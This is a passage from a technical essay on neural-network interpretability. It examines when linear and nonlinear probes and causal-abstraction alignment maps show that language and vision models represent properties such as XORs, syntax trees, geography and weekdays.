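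Results on photographs were similar. With 40 yes/no attributes of celebrity faces, the pretrained models reached 28 to 36% of the ceiling and the untrained ones 7 to 11%. But the untrained models scored higher on 3D Shapes, a set of pictures of single objects against plain backgrounds. Linear probes did equally well on both versions of DINOv3 (0.96), while the reverse score was 0.67 for the untrained version and 0.11 for the pretrained one. A few properties determine most of the pixels in such pictures, so a network that stays close to its input gets a high score without learning anything.

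Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat the tests only as necessary conditions. They also acknowledge that a property stored faithfully along a curve gets a low score. In the five-pixel example, only position varies and the vector records it exactly, yet the reverse score is 25%. A low score rules out a linear world model, but it doesn't distinguish a curved code that the network relies on from a by-product.

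### XORs that a language model had no reason to compute

In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) found that linear probes can often decode the XOR of two linearly decodable properties from a language model. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had suggested this, and Marks ran the experiment to refute the idea, calling it "absolutely bonkers".

The experiment used statements such as "The city of Chicago is not in the United States." Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Marks trained linear probes on the layer 14 activations of Llama 2 13B at the final full stop. The probes detected whether exactly one of two things was true (their XOR): that the statement began with "Alice" and that it contained "not". The model has no obvious use for this combination. Probes also detected the XOR in sentences that contained "true" or "false" and then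 "banana" or "shed". In every case Marks checked, the XOR probes were perfect or nearly perfect on held-out statements.

Marks's XOR result calls for caution. The dataset had about 3,000 statements, fewer than the 5,120 numbers in each vector, and Marks later acknowledged that the training and test sets weren't fully independent. When one reader tried to replicate the result on 100,000 Amazon reviews with a different model, probes for the separate properties were more than 90% accurate, but the XOR probe never exceeded 75%. A linear probe can reach 75% by getting three of the four combinations right.

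A model also cannot make every combination of many properties linearly decodable. Another reader proved that doing so for all the XORs among *n* independent properties, including XORs of three or more, takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) dimensions. For 25 properties, that is about 5,800 dimensions, more than Llama 2 13B has.

### How an XOR becomes decodable by accident

A small departure from simple addition is enough. Let *a* and *b* be two properties, each 0 or 1, and suppose that they contribute

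*a* · *u* + *b* · *v* + *ab* · *w*

to the activation vector. If *w* is zero, the four combinations form a parallelogram, which lies in a plane, and no linear probe can read the XOR. If *w* points even slightly out of that plane, the four points are in three dimensions and Cover's formula gives all 16 labellings. A probe can then measure *ab* along the new direction and compute

XOR = *a* + *b* − 2*ab*

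as a weighted sum. The length of *w* matters only in comparison with the other variation in that direction. From this point of view it is the undecodable XOR that needs special conditions.

One reader of Marks's post suggested that such a term comes from attention. A head that helps transfer both properties has limited attention, so it may transfer "Alice" slightly less strongly when "not" is present. Marks's best guess, though not a fully satisfying one, was that the model computes many useful properties that happen to correlate with *ab*, and that a probe can add them up. Random features alone don't seem to be enough. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, linear probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but the XOR probe was at most 75% accurate.

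Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, found another source in a small network. The network had 100 yes/no inputs, with three on at a time, and learned to make the AND of every pair linearly readable from 1,000 neurons. Each neuron gave every input one of two weights, roughly 0.1 or −0.25, so the neurons fall into four groups for any pair of inputs. Group A has the positive weight for both inputs, B₁ only for the first, B₂ only for the second, and C for neither. The table shows their approximate responses, ignoring the other inputs.

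| Input 1 | Input 2 | A | B₁ | B₂ | C | AND = 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) | XOR = (20/3)(B₁ + B₂ − 2C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The network was trained to compute only the AND, but a linear probe can also decode the XOR from the same neurons. In a forum version of the work, *Computational superposition in a toy model*, Newgas adds that the two inputs can belong to different tasks. If one set of neurons processes two unrelated groups of inputs, a linear probe can also decode the XOR of an input from one group and an input from the other.

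Newgas got similar results with random first-layer weights, which is hard to reconcile with Marks's results from a shuffled model. The results may differ because the toy network received its inputs directly, while a shuffled transformer would also have to bring "Alice" and "not" together through random attention heads.

### Why probes still generalise

Marks argued that if XORs are so easy to decode, linear probes should fail whenever conditions change. Suppose a probe for *a* is trained only on examples in which *b* is false. The XOR of *a* and *b* then always equals *a*, so the probe relies on both *a* and the XOR. When *b* is true, the XOR is the opposite of *a*. If the directions for *a* and the XOR have the same variance, their contributions cancel and the probe's accuracy falls to chance.

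Yet a probe trained to tell whether Alice's statements were true also worked on Bob's, though a probe trained on statements without "not" did less well on statements with it. The probe probably transferred from Alice to Bob because XOR directions have less variance. In Marks's plots, "Alice" and "not" appeared among the first three principal components, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth.

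Suppose *a* and the XOR are each 1 or −1, and the activations store *a* at size 1 and the XOR at size *s*. The probe learns weights proportional to 1 and *s*, which give a score of (1 + *s*²)*a* in training and (1 − *s*²)*a* when *b* is true. At *s* = ½, the score for *a* = 1 falls from 1.25 to 0.75 but keeps the right sign. Newgas reached a similar conclusion for the toy network, where reading an XOR takes considerably larger weights than reading a single input, so a probe trained with a penalty on large weights will rely more on the input.

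Two properties may be equally decodable even though one accounts for far more of the variance in the activations. The probe's accuracy would not show this difference, so variance is useful information, even though the reverse score is a poor test of whether the network uses a property.

### Is a decodable property one that the network computed?

Marks's results make it harder to treat linear decodability as a sign that a network computed a feature for its own use. A linear probe for "exactly one of 'Alice' and 'not'" can be accurate because the model handles the two words slightly differently when they occur together. Garg and colleagues add that a layer can make exponentially many features linearly accessible, but the next layer has a limited number of neurons, and each takes only one weighted sum. The next layer therefore cannot read most of the features a linear probe could find, at least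 not individually.

In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) had language models evaluate nested true/false expressions step by step. Linear probes for an intermediate result stayed accurate long after the model had computed it. The researchers also measured how many randomly chosen dimensions were needed to separate the "true" cases from the "false" ones. The two groups were easiest to separate just before the model wrote the result. They then became harder to separate, and somewhat easier again when a later step needed the result. The researchers conclude that information can be retrievable without being ready for use. The match in timing supports this, but it doesn't show that the model depends on the easier separation.

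In Othello, by contrast, linear probes could barely recover a disc's colour, which is also an XOR, of the disc's owner and the player to move. The network must represent the two properties almost purely as a sum, with an interaction term too small to find among the other variation between positions. This fits the game's symmetry, because rules that apply equally to both players never require combining ownership with colour.

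Symmetry can't be the whole explanation, since Llama had no obvious need to combine "true" with "banana" either. Marks's sentences were short and followed fixed templates, so little else varied that could have hidden a small interaction. Othello positions and Amazon reviews vary widely, and the XOR probe also reached only 75% on the reviews. Repeating Marks's experiment on more varied text would show whether accidental XORs are common or mostly a product of uniform sentences. If they are common, a linear probe's failure on an XOR is more informative, because it suggests that the network neither computed the XOR nor mixed its two parts enough for the probe to detect it.

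## Pretrained models: how much nonlinear probes add

On a model trained on Othello games, an MLP probe beat a linear one by 24 percentage points until Nanda found better labels. Gaps on pretrained language models are often much smaller. Hewitt and Liang's linear and MLP probes for parts of speech in ELMo differed in accuracy by 0.1 points, and a degree-2 probe was slightly worse than a linear one at telling singular from plural in Pythia-70m. Lee and Kondor found large gains for subject–verb agreement, but on a task that required multiplying features. Researchers disagree about syntax trees and geography, where some have found that nonlinear probes do consistently better.

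### Syntax trees as distances

A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. The structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019, tests whether words that are close in this tree are also close in the activations. In "the dog barked", "the" is one step from "dog" and two steps from "barked". The probe learns a single matrix *B*, and the squared distance between words *i* and *j* is

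‖*B h*ᵢ − *B h*ⱼ‖²

where *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are their activation vectors. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, write out the training objective, which is to make these squared distances match the numbers of steps. To recover a tree, researchers then link up the words so that the total length of the links is as small as possible.

Squaring is necessary because ordinary distances can't fit most trees. Suppose three words all depend on the same verb. Each is one step from the verb and two steps from the other two words. With ordinary distances, any two of these words would have to lie on opposite sides of the verb, and a third word can't be opposite both. With squared distances, we can put the verb at (0, 0, 0) and the words at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each word is then at a squared distance of 1 from the verb and 2 from each of the other words.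 The same construction works for any tree if every link has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

Researchers call this a linear probe, but only the map *B* is linear. The squared distance is a sum of products of activations, as in a degree-2 probe.

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, saw no reason to expect BERT to store syntax in a form that suits a linear map. They replaced the distance with one based on a radial basis function, or RBF:

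*d*² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖*B h*ᵢ − *B h*ⱼ‖² / 2*σ*²)

where *σ* sets the scale. This probe has exactly as many weights as the linear one, so a better score can't be the result of a bigger probe. They trained both on the last layer of multilingual BERT, with up to 12,000 sentences per language. The table gives the percentage of tree links that each probe found and the rank correlation between its distances and the true ones.

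| Language | Links, linear (%) | Links, RBF (%) | Correlation, linear | Correlation, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| English | 58.0 | 62.8 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The RBF probe found more links in all six languages, and every difference was statistically significant. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly. They suggest that the RBF works well because it resembles attention, which also applies an exponential to the similarity of two projected vectors.

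Their formula doesn't support this conclusion. The RBF distance always rises when the linear distance rises, so for a given *B* the two probes rank all pairs of words in the same order. The tree-building method and the rank correlation both use only this order, so a linear probe given the matrix *B* from a trained RBF probe would get the same score on both measures. Some linear probe was therefore already as good as the best RBF probe, and training missed it because it was minimising a different loss.

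The two losses differ mainly in how they treat distant words. The RBF distance can't exceed √2, so moving two distant words further apart hardly changes the loss. Training therefore concentrates on words that are close in the tree, which matter for finding links. White and colleagues give this as a likely reason why the RBF probe did better on links than on correlation. The loss they print for the linear probe uses the unsquared distance. If their code also did, the linear probe could not have fitted a verb with three dependents exactly.

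Pal and Pawar could not reproduce the RBF probe and designed their own, which applies the nonlinear function to each word's vector before taking the distance. The argument about order doesn't apply to this version. On BERT's last layer, their probe found 69.7% of the links in English sentences, compared with 66.7% for the linear probe. On the larger version of BERT, the scores were 60.8% and 60.1%. The three-point gain is weak evidence of a nonlinear code because it nearly disappears in a closely related model.

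### Two studies of geography

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran tens of thousands of names through the Llama 2 models and trained probes on the activation vector at the last token of each name. The probes predicted latitude and longitude for places, and a date for historical figures, works of entertainment and news headlines. The linear probe was a ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and the MLP probe had 256 hidden units. The table gives *R*² on held-out names, using activations from about 60% of the way through each model.

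| Names | Linear, 7B | MLP, 7B | Linear, 13B | MLP, 13B | Linear, 70B | MLP, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.896 | 0.916 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.819 | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.204 | 0.237 | 0.230 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.804 | 0.818 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Entertainment | 0.788 | 0.746 | 0.806 | 0.808 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
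| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.467 | 0.645 | 0.656 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The MLP probe outperformed the linear probe in 9 of the 18 comparisons but did slightly worse on average. An MLP of this size can express any linear probe exactly, since *x* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*), so a shortfall such as the 0.097 for headlines must come from training or overfitting. If these effects can be that large, a single gain of 0.02 is weak evidence that a nonlinear probe helps.

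The gain for world places is harder to dismiss because it appears in all three models. Though small, it accounts for 13 to 19% of the variance that the linear probe left unexplained. The gain may come from the choice of latitude and longitude as targets, since these are angles on a sphere. If a model stored each place as three coordinates on a globe, latitude and longitude would be nonlinear functions of those coordinates, which an MLP probe could fit better than a linear one. Within one country or city the surface is nearly flat, so the gain should shrink, and in the table it is mostly smaller for the United States and absent for New York. Training linear probes to predict the three coordinates instead would test this explanation.

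A high linear score doesn't show that Llama 2 has a map, either. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the model might only have a separate direction for each country. A linear probe could learn to assign each direction the latitude and longitude of that country's centre, so the geography would come from the probe. They tested this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places that the probe puts closer to that place's true location than the place itself. Guessing would give an error of 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction relative to others, but not in the right location. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has learned some geography.

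Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, got a different result with two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). They trained MLP probes of many widths and depths to locate cities, and these consistently beat linear probes, especially on GPT-Neo. Widening the MLP helped a lot at first, then hardly at all, and adding layers beyond the third made little difference. They note that their result contradicts Gurnee and Tegmark but don't explain why.

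The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their disagreement. Chen and colleagues compared the probes by the distance over the earth's surface between the predicted and actual locations. Fitting a linear probe to minimize this distance is a non-convex problem, so the probe could have got stuck in a poor solution. Their formulas also include no penalty on large weights, while Gurnee and Tegmark tuned one for every linear probe.

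The activation vectors were different too. Chen and colleagues used the prompt "The latitude and longitude of … is" and averaged the vectors of all its tokens. They added the administrative district to each city's name, as in "London, Ontario". By the last token of the name, attention can combine the two parts into one location. GPT-Neo's attention can't use later tokens, so its vector for "London" can't contain anything about "Ontario", and averaging over tokens leaves more of the combining to the probe. DeBERTa's attention works in both directions, so each of its vectors can draw on the whole name. This might be why the MLP probes helped more on GPT-Neo.

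Model size is another possible explanation, but the gain for world places was about the same in the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2. The studies don't overlap enough to separate these causes. That would require training both kinds of probe on GPT-Neo with the same loss, a tuned penalty and the last token of each name. Until then, the results of Chen and colleagues give little reason to think that GPT-Neo stores geography nonlinearly.

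### Conclusions that do not depend on the probe

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* found no advantage for nonlinear probes. The probes had to identify the spatial relation in sentences of the form "The cup is above the table" from activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Linear probes were 100% accurate at layers 8, 16 and 24, and MLP probes scored 100%, 100% and 97%. But each sentence states the relation in words, so the model only had to retain a word. The linear probes were also already perfect, so the comparison could not have shown whether the model also encodes the relation nonlinearly.

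The task in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* was harder. The models read instructions such as "Turn to the right by 90 degrees" and had to work out what they would then see. Linear probes recovered the direction and angle of each turn with more than 99% accuracy in most layers, but they did much worse on the resulting orientation. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, their accuracy on orientation rose until about layer 20 and then fell. MLP probes scored higher on both Qwen and LLaMA2-7B-chat, but Qwen stayed ahead and its accuracy peaked in the same place. The MLP probes therefore didn't change the paper's conclusions, which compare models and layers.

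An MLP probe's higher accuracy would be a misleading measure of how well the models track orientation. Turning right by 90 degrees leaves you facing the same way as turning left by 270, and the opposite way from turning right by 270 or left by 90. After one such turn, the orientation is therefore the XOR of the direction and the angle, both of which are almost perfectly linearly decodable. An MLP probe can compute the orientation from these two even if the model never did.

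### Days of the week on a circle

Some features seem to need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. They used sparse autoencoders to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for such features and found that both models arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months around another.

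Whether a linear probe can read the day from this circle depends on what it has to predict. If we number the days from 0 to 6 and place them at equally spaced angles *θ* around a circle of radius 1, the best linear estimate of the day's number is 3 − cos *θ* − 2.08 sin *θ*, shown in the last column.

| Day | Number | cos *θ* | sin *θ* | Linear estimate of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.0 |
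| Tuesday | 1 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.8 |
| Wednesday | 2 | −0.22 | 0.97 | 1.2 |
| Thursday | 3 | −0.90 | 0.43 | 3.0 |
| Friday | 4 | −0.90 | −0.43 | 4.8 |
| Saturday | 5 | −0.22 | −0.97 | 5.2 |
| Sunday | 6 | 0.62 | −0.78 | 4.0 |

The estimate explains only 66% of the variance. It gives Monday the number for Wednesday and Sunday the number for Friday, because the number drops from 6 to 0 between two neighbouring points and a linear function can't reproduce that drop. Predicting the angle in degrees fails in the same way. An MLP probe can fit all seven numbers exactly, so a researcher who chose this target would find a large gap between the two probes and might report a nonlinear representation.

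If the targets are cos *θ* and sin *θ* instead, a linear probe makes no errors. A linear probe that scores each of the seven days also succeeds, because the correct day gets the highest score. Whether a linear probe can predict a yes/no label depends on which days the label groups together. A straight line separates Saturday and Sunday from the other days, but no line in this plane separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest.

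A real activation vector has thousands of dimensions, so a linear probe on the whole vector could probably learn any numbering of the seven days. Engels and colleagues therefore reduced the vectors to five principal components before training a linear probe to predict the cosine and sine. Their edits to the activations give better evidence for the circle. They used 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", of which Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. In an early layer, they replaced the point on the circle with the point for another day. They set the rest of the activation vector to its average over all the questions, so that other traces of the original day could not interfere. This had almost the same effect on the answers as replacing the whole activation vector with the one from a question about the other day.

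Attention may be one reason networks store such quantities on a curve. Suppose a head should attend to whichever position has the same day as the current one. If each day were stored as a single number, the score would be a linear function of that number, so it could never be highest for a day in the middle of the week. If the days are points on a unit circle, the dot product of two points is the cosine of the angle between them, which is largest when the days match. The head's query and key matrices can also rotate one of the points, so that the score is highest for, say, two days later.

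Lee and colleagues list other curved representations, including a spiral for the numbers in two-digit addition in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B. If a spiral also advances steadily in one direction, like a spring, a linear probe can read both the position around the cycle and, from that direction, the number itself.

### Does a circle count as linear?

A circle of points for the days of the week can meet both of Chris Olah's conditions for a linear representation, that features add and that a feature's vector gets longer as the feature gets more intense. The point for Monday is a vector that the network adds to everything else in the residual stream, and a stronger signal for Monday would move the point outward at the same angle. Engels and colleagues found that the points vary in intensity, which makes the shape more like a cone than a circle. They accept that such features are linear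 in that they occupy a low-dimensional linear subspace, and call them nonlinear only because that subspace has more than one dimension.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless count circular features as counterexamples to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which requires each feature to have a single direction. Another objection is that Olah's definition is too generous once features can have several dimensions. Two independent yes/no properties span a plane, and someone could call the pair one two-dimensional feature that the network represents linearly. The XOR of the two properties would then be a property of a linearly represented feature, although no linear probe could read it.

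The definition of irreducible features rules out this example, because independent properties can be split. It works less well for correlated properties, which may not split even if the network uses each of them separately. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and involves no interventions. Olah's definition concerns how the network stores a feature, not which labels a researcher can read from it, and this matters more for the choice of probe. A network can store the days linearly by this definition, and a linear probe for the day's number can still fail.

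It is also uncertain whether the weekday circle is a single feature. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday, which they took as a sign that the points between the days have a meaning. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. Mentioning a time of day moved the points by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved them about as much. Pushing the activations halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. The model evidently represents the time of day somewhere else.

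For sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the points mostly stayed near the angle of one day rather than settling between the two, and moved towards the centre as the sentence became less certain. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states, like the spokes of a wheel.

On that reading, each day could be an ordinary one-dimensional feature with its own direction and strength. The seven features would share a plane, much like the five overlapping features in the earlier superposition example. The best-known circular feature would then fit the strong form of the hypothesis. But weekdays are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues have not yet tested continuous properties such as colour, for which a true curve seems more likely. They also found that the model's output is least sensitive to small changes near the seven days, but they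 caution that its tendency to predict weekday names explains a substantial part of this result.

### How to read a gap of a few points

Suppose an MLP probe is two points more accurate than a linear probe on 1,000 test examples. Whether this gap could be chance depends on how often the two probes disagree, which can't be determined from their accuracies alone. If the MLP probe corrects 40 of the linear probe's errors and makes 20 new ones, the standard error of the gap is about 0.8 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation. If it corrects 120 and makes 100 new ones, the gap is the same but the standard error is about 1.5 points, large enough that chance could explain the gap.

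A gap that isn't due to chance may still come from how researchers trained the probes. Tuning removed most of the MLP's advantage on Hewitt and Liang's dependency edges, and the syntax results for multilingual BERT show that even a significant gain in six languages can come from the loss function alone. A fair comparison therefore needs the same loss function for both probes, penalties tuned separately for each, and several training runs of the MLP.

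If the gap remains after these checks, the label is the next thing to check. Replacing an angle with its sine and cosine, or "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", may close the gap. If it does, the network probably stores the property in a form that a linear map can recover. If no relabelling helps, the MLP probe may still be combining properties that the network stores separately, as it could with direction and angle.

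A small gap doesn't rule out a nonlinear code, either. Suppose one example in twenty involves an XOR, which leaves a linear probe at chance on those examples, and the linear probe matches the MLP probe on the rest. If the MLP probe gets all the XOR examples right, the overall gap is only 2.5 points. A slight improvement spread evenly over all the examples would produce the same gap, so it is worth checking which examples account for it.

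## Whether interventions can settle the question

The evidence is mixed on whether a probe's accuracy in detecting a property indicates that the network uses it. Belinkov cites one study in which models tended to rely on the properties that were easiest to extract. In another, the layers where probes did best were not always the ones that mattered when researchers trained the model further on the same task. Researchers usually address such doubts by intervening on the activations. But they have to decide which change to the activations counts as a change to the property, so they must again choose between linear and nonlinear methods.

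### Three conditions for representation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) takes three conditions for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be capable of misrepresenting the property.

The first condition is easy to meet. Any type of probe that predicts the property well on held-out inputs is enough, so even a property that only an MLP probe can find meets the condition.

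A researcher can test whether a model uses a property by making the property harder to read from the activations, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If an edit that removes grammatical number makes the two equally likely, the model was probably using number. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, it still has the number right, and the edit must have disturbed something else.

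The third condition is that correcting a faulty representation should correct the errors it causes. Suppose a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that the activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. Editing the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun should then lead the model to judge the sentence grammatical.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the third condition, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain successes and failures. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, keep the condition but point out a difficulty. If a network makes one mistake, an algorithm with the same mistake built in describes the network better than the correct algorithm does. Anyone who says that the network misrepresented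 something therefore has to prefer the correct algorithm, which is simpler but fits less well.

The tests for use and misrepresentation both depend on a choice of probes. Nobody knows in advance how the later layers decode a property, so Harding requires an edit to work for every probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers. Harding suggests considering only linear probes, and only probes no larger than necessary, but treats both restrictions as open to revision. If only linear probes qualify, the test for use can't be applied to a property that only an MLP probe finds, because no linear probe reads the property and so an edit has no linear reading to weaken. If MLP probes also qualify, the edit must change their predictions too.

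### Swapping a variable between two inputs

Some interventions don't need a probe. The simplest replaces the whole activation vector with the one from another input. This changes a single property only if the two inputs differ only in that property, and such pairs are hard to find outside simple sentences. Harding adds that the method assumes the network represents the second input correctly, which is part of what the researcher wants to find out.

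An alignment map allows researchers to swap one variable at a time. Consider a network that sees two pairs of shapes and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. One algorithm for this task checks the left pair, checks the right pair, and compares the two results. If the network works this way, replacing its result for the left pair with the result from another input should change the answer accordingly:

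| | Left pair | Right pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | match | differ | no |
| Source input | differ | match | no |
| Base input with the source's left result | differ | differ | yes |

The alignment map *φ* is a reversible function that rewrites the activation vector as another list of the same length, in which certain numbers stand for the variable. The researcher applies *φ* to the activations for both inputs, copies the variable's numbers from the source to the base, and converts the result back into an activation vector:

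*h*′ = *φ*⁻¹(*φ*(*h*_base) with the variable's numbers taken from *φ*(*h*_source))

The network then continues from *h*′. Researchers keep the network's weights fixed and train *φ* on many pairs of inputs so that the network's answer after each swap matches the algorithm's. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the percentage of held-out pairs on which the two answers agree. *φ* is usually a rotation, so this method can find only variables that the network stores in a linear subspace.

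### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if *φ* can be any reversible function. They prove that a perfect match then exists between a network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, whether or not the network works in that way. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, so that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts of finite length.
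- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, and for every possible answer, some activation vector makes the rest of the network give that answer.
- The network is large enough to assign each of the algorithm's variables to a number of its own, in the right order, with at least one number to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption also underlies the theorem about BERT and the sentence. Sutter and colleagues show that this assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores the limited precision of computers.

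To see how the proof works, suppose that a layer has only two numbers, one for the variable and one left over. Let *φ* turn the activation vector for input 5 into (5, 5), the vector for input 8 into (8, 8), and so on. Each number then identifies the input, so the first number alone determines the variable's value. Swapping the variable from input 8 into the run on input 5 gives (8, 5). No input produces this pair, so *φ*⁻¹ can send it to any activation vector not already assigned to another pair. The algorithm determines the correct answer for this combination, and by the third assumption some activation vector makes the network give that answer. Infinitely many vectors do, enough for every such pair to have its own, so *φ* remains reversible.

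The map itself identifies the two inputs, runs the algorithm on them, and selects an activation vector that leads to the right answer. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting, since the map needs complete information about the network and its activations. Their proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

The fifth assumption matters only when the swap changes nothing. For example, replacing the first 5 in (5, 5) with another 5 leaves the network's answer unchanged, so the network passes only if that answer is correct. But a test pair normally consists of two different inputs, so a network that can't do the task at all might still get a nearly perfect score.

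### Perfect scores from random networks

Sutter and colleagues found such scores in practice. They compared rotations with nonlinear maps, using reversible neural networks of various sizes as the nonlinear maps. Their first task was the one with two pairs, but with short lists of numbers instead of shapes. A small three-layer MLP learned it almost perfectly. With rotations, the MLP matched the algorithm much less closely in the third layer than in the first two, but with a large nonlinear map, it matched almost perfectly in all three. The largest maps also scored over 80% on networks with random weights.

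However, maps of practical size did not match every algorithm to the network. One algorithm copies the first of the four lists into a variable and does the rest in a single step, and its score stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the activations contained the first list but the nonlinear map was too small to use it.

In the second task, Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben were at the market, and Ben gave a mango to", where the answer is "Anna". The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, then outputs the other person's name. Only the two largest models learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps in the middle layer matched the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was 100% for all of them when the models' weights were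 random.

For the largest model, Sutter and colleagues also tracked how large a map needed to be as training went on. The model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps.

| Alignment map | Match with Pythia-410M |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear, 8 layers | nearly perfect throughout training, including at the start |
| Nonlinear, 4 layers | often nearly perfect, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Nonlinear, 1 or 2 layers | perfect only later in training |
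| Rotation | close to perfect only at the end, roughly in line with the model's own accuracy |

A high score with the eight-layer map is therefore no evidence of what the model has learned. The change in the smaller maps' scores is more informative because it shows that training made the variable easier to find. An untrained network is as useful a baseline for interventions as it is for probes.

Sutter and colleagues describe the choice of map as a dilemma. Rotations can miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly, while unrestricted maps find every variable in every network. The rotation's score followed the model's progress most closely, so they lean towards the linear representation hypothesis, but they say they can't justify that intuition formally. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they too may learn part of the task. The researchers recommend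 linear maps when there is reason to think the variable is linear, and otherwise balancing the map's complexity against its accuracy.

It is uncertain how much researchers would lose by allowing only linear maps. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that had been found in nonlinear form in a pretrained large language model. They classed the circular representations of weekdays and months as multidimensional linear features. But the research they reviewed mostly assumed that linear maps would find any variable present, so it was unlikely to find a nonlinear one.

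### Requiring maps to be simple or to generalise

One way out of the dilemma would be to require that a map work on new kinds of input. The maps for the random Pythia models scored perfectly on sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should play a central role in such studies. Geiger and colleagues, drawing on the philosophy of computation, also argue that the choice of admissible maps should depend on generalisation and prediction.

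This requirement rules out maps that work like lookup tables. It doesn't rule out maps that combine properties the network stores separately, which is the same weakness that selectivity has as a test for probes. An example from Geiger and colleagues makes this clear. Suppose that a circuit for the task with two pairs never checks the right pair separately. It stores whether the left pair matches, *a*, and the final answer, *r*, which it computes from all four shapes in one step. Whether the right pair matches, *b*, then follows from the other two, because *b* is 1 exactly when *a* and *r* agree:

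| Left pair matches (*a*) | Final answer (*r*) | Right pair matches (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the opposite of an XOR, so an MLP probe can read *b* from *a* and *r* but a linear probe can't. The function that turns (*a*, *r*) into (*a*, *b*) is reversible, so a researcher can use it as an alignment map. Suppose the base input has *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, and the source has *b* = 0. After the swap, the base has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which the inverse map turns into *r* = 0. The circuit outputs "no", as the algorithm does when only the left pair matches. Every other swap works too. The score is 100%, and the map is very simple and generalises to any shapes.

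But the rest of the circuit only passes on *r*. Changing *b* affects the answer if we hold *a* fixed, because *r* then has to change, but not if we hold *r* fixed and let *a* change. Harding's condition that an edit leave all other properties unchanged doesn't help, because *b* can't change when both *a* and *r* are fixed.

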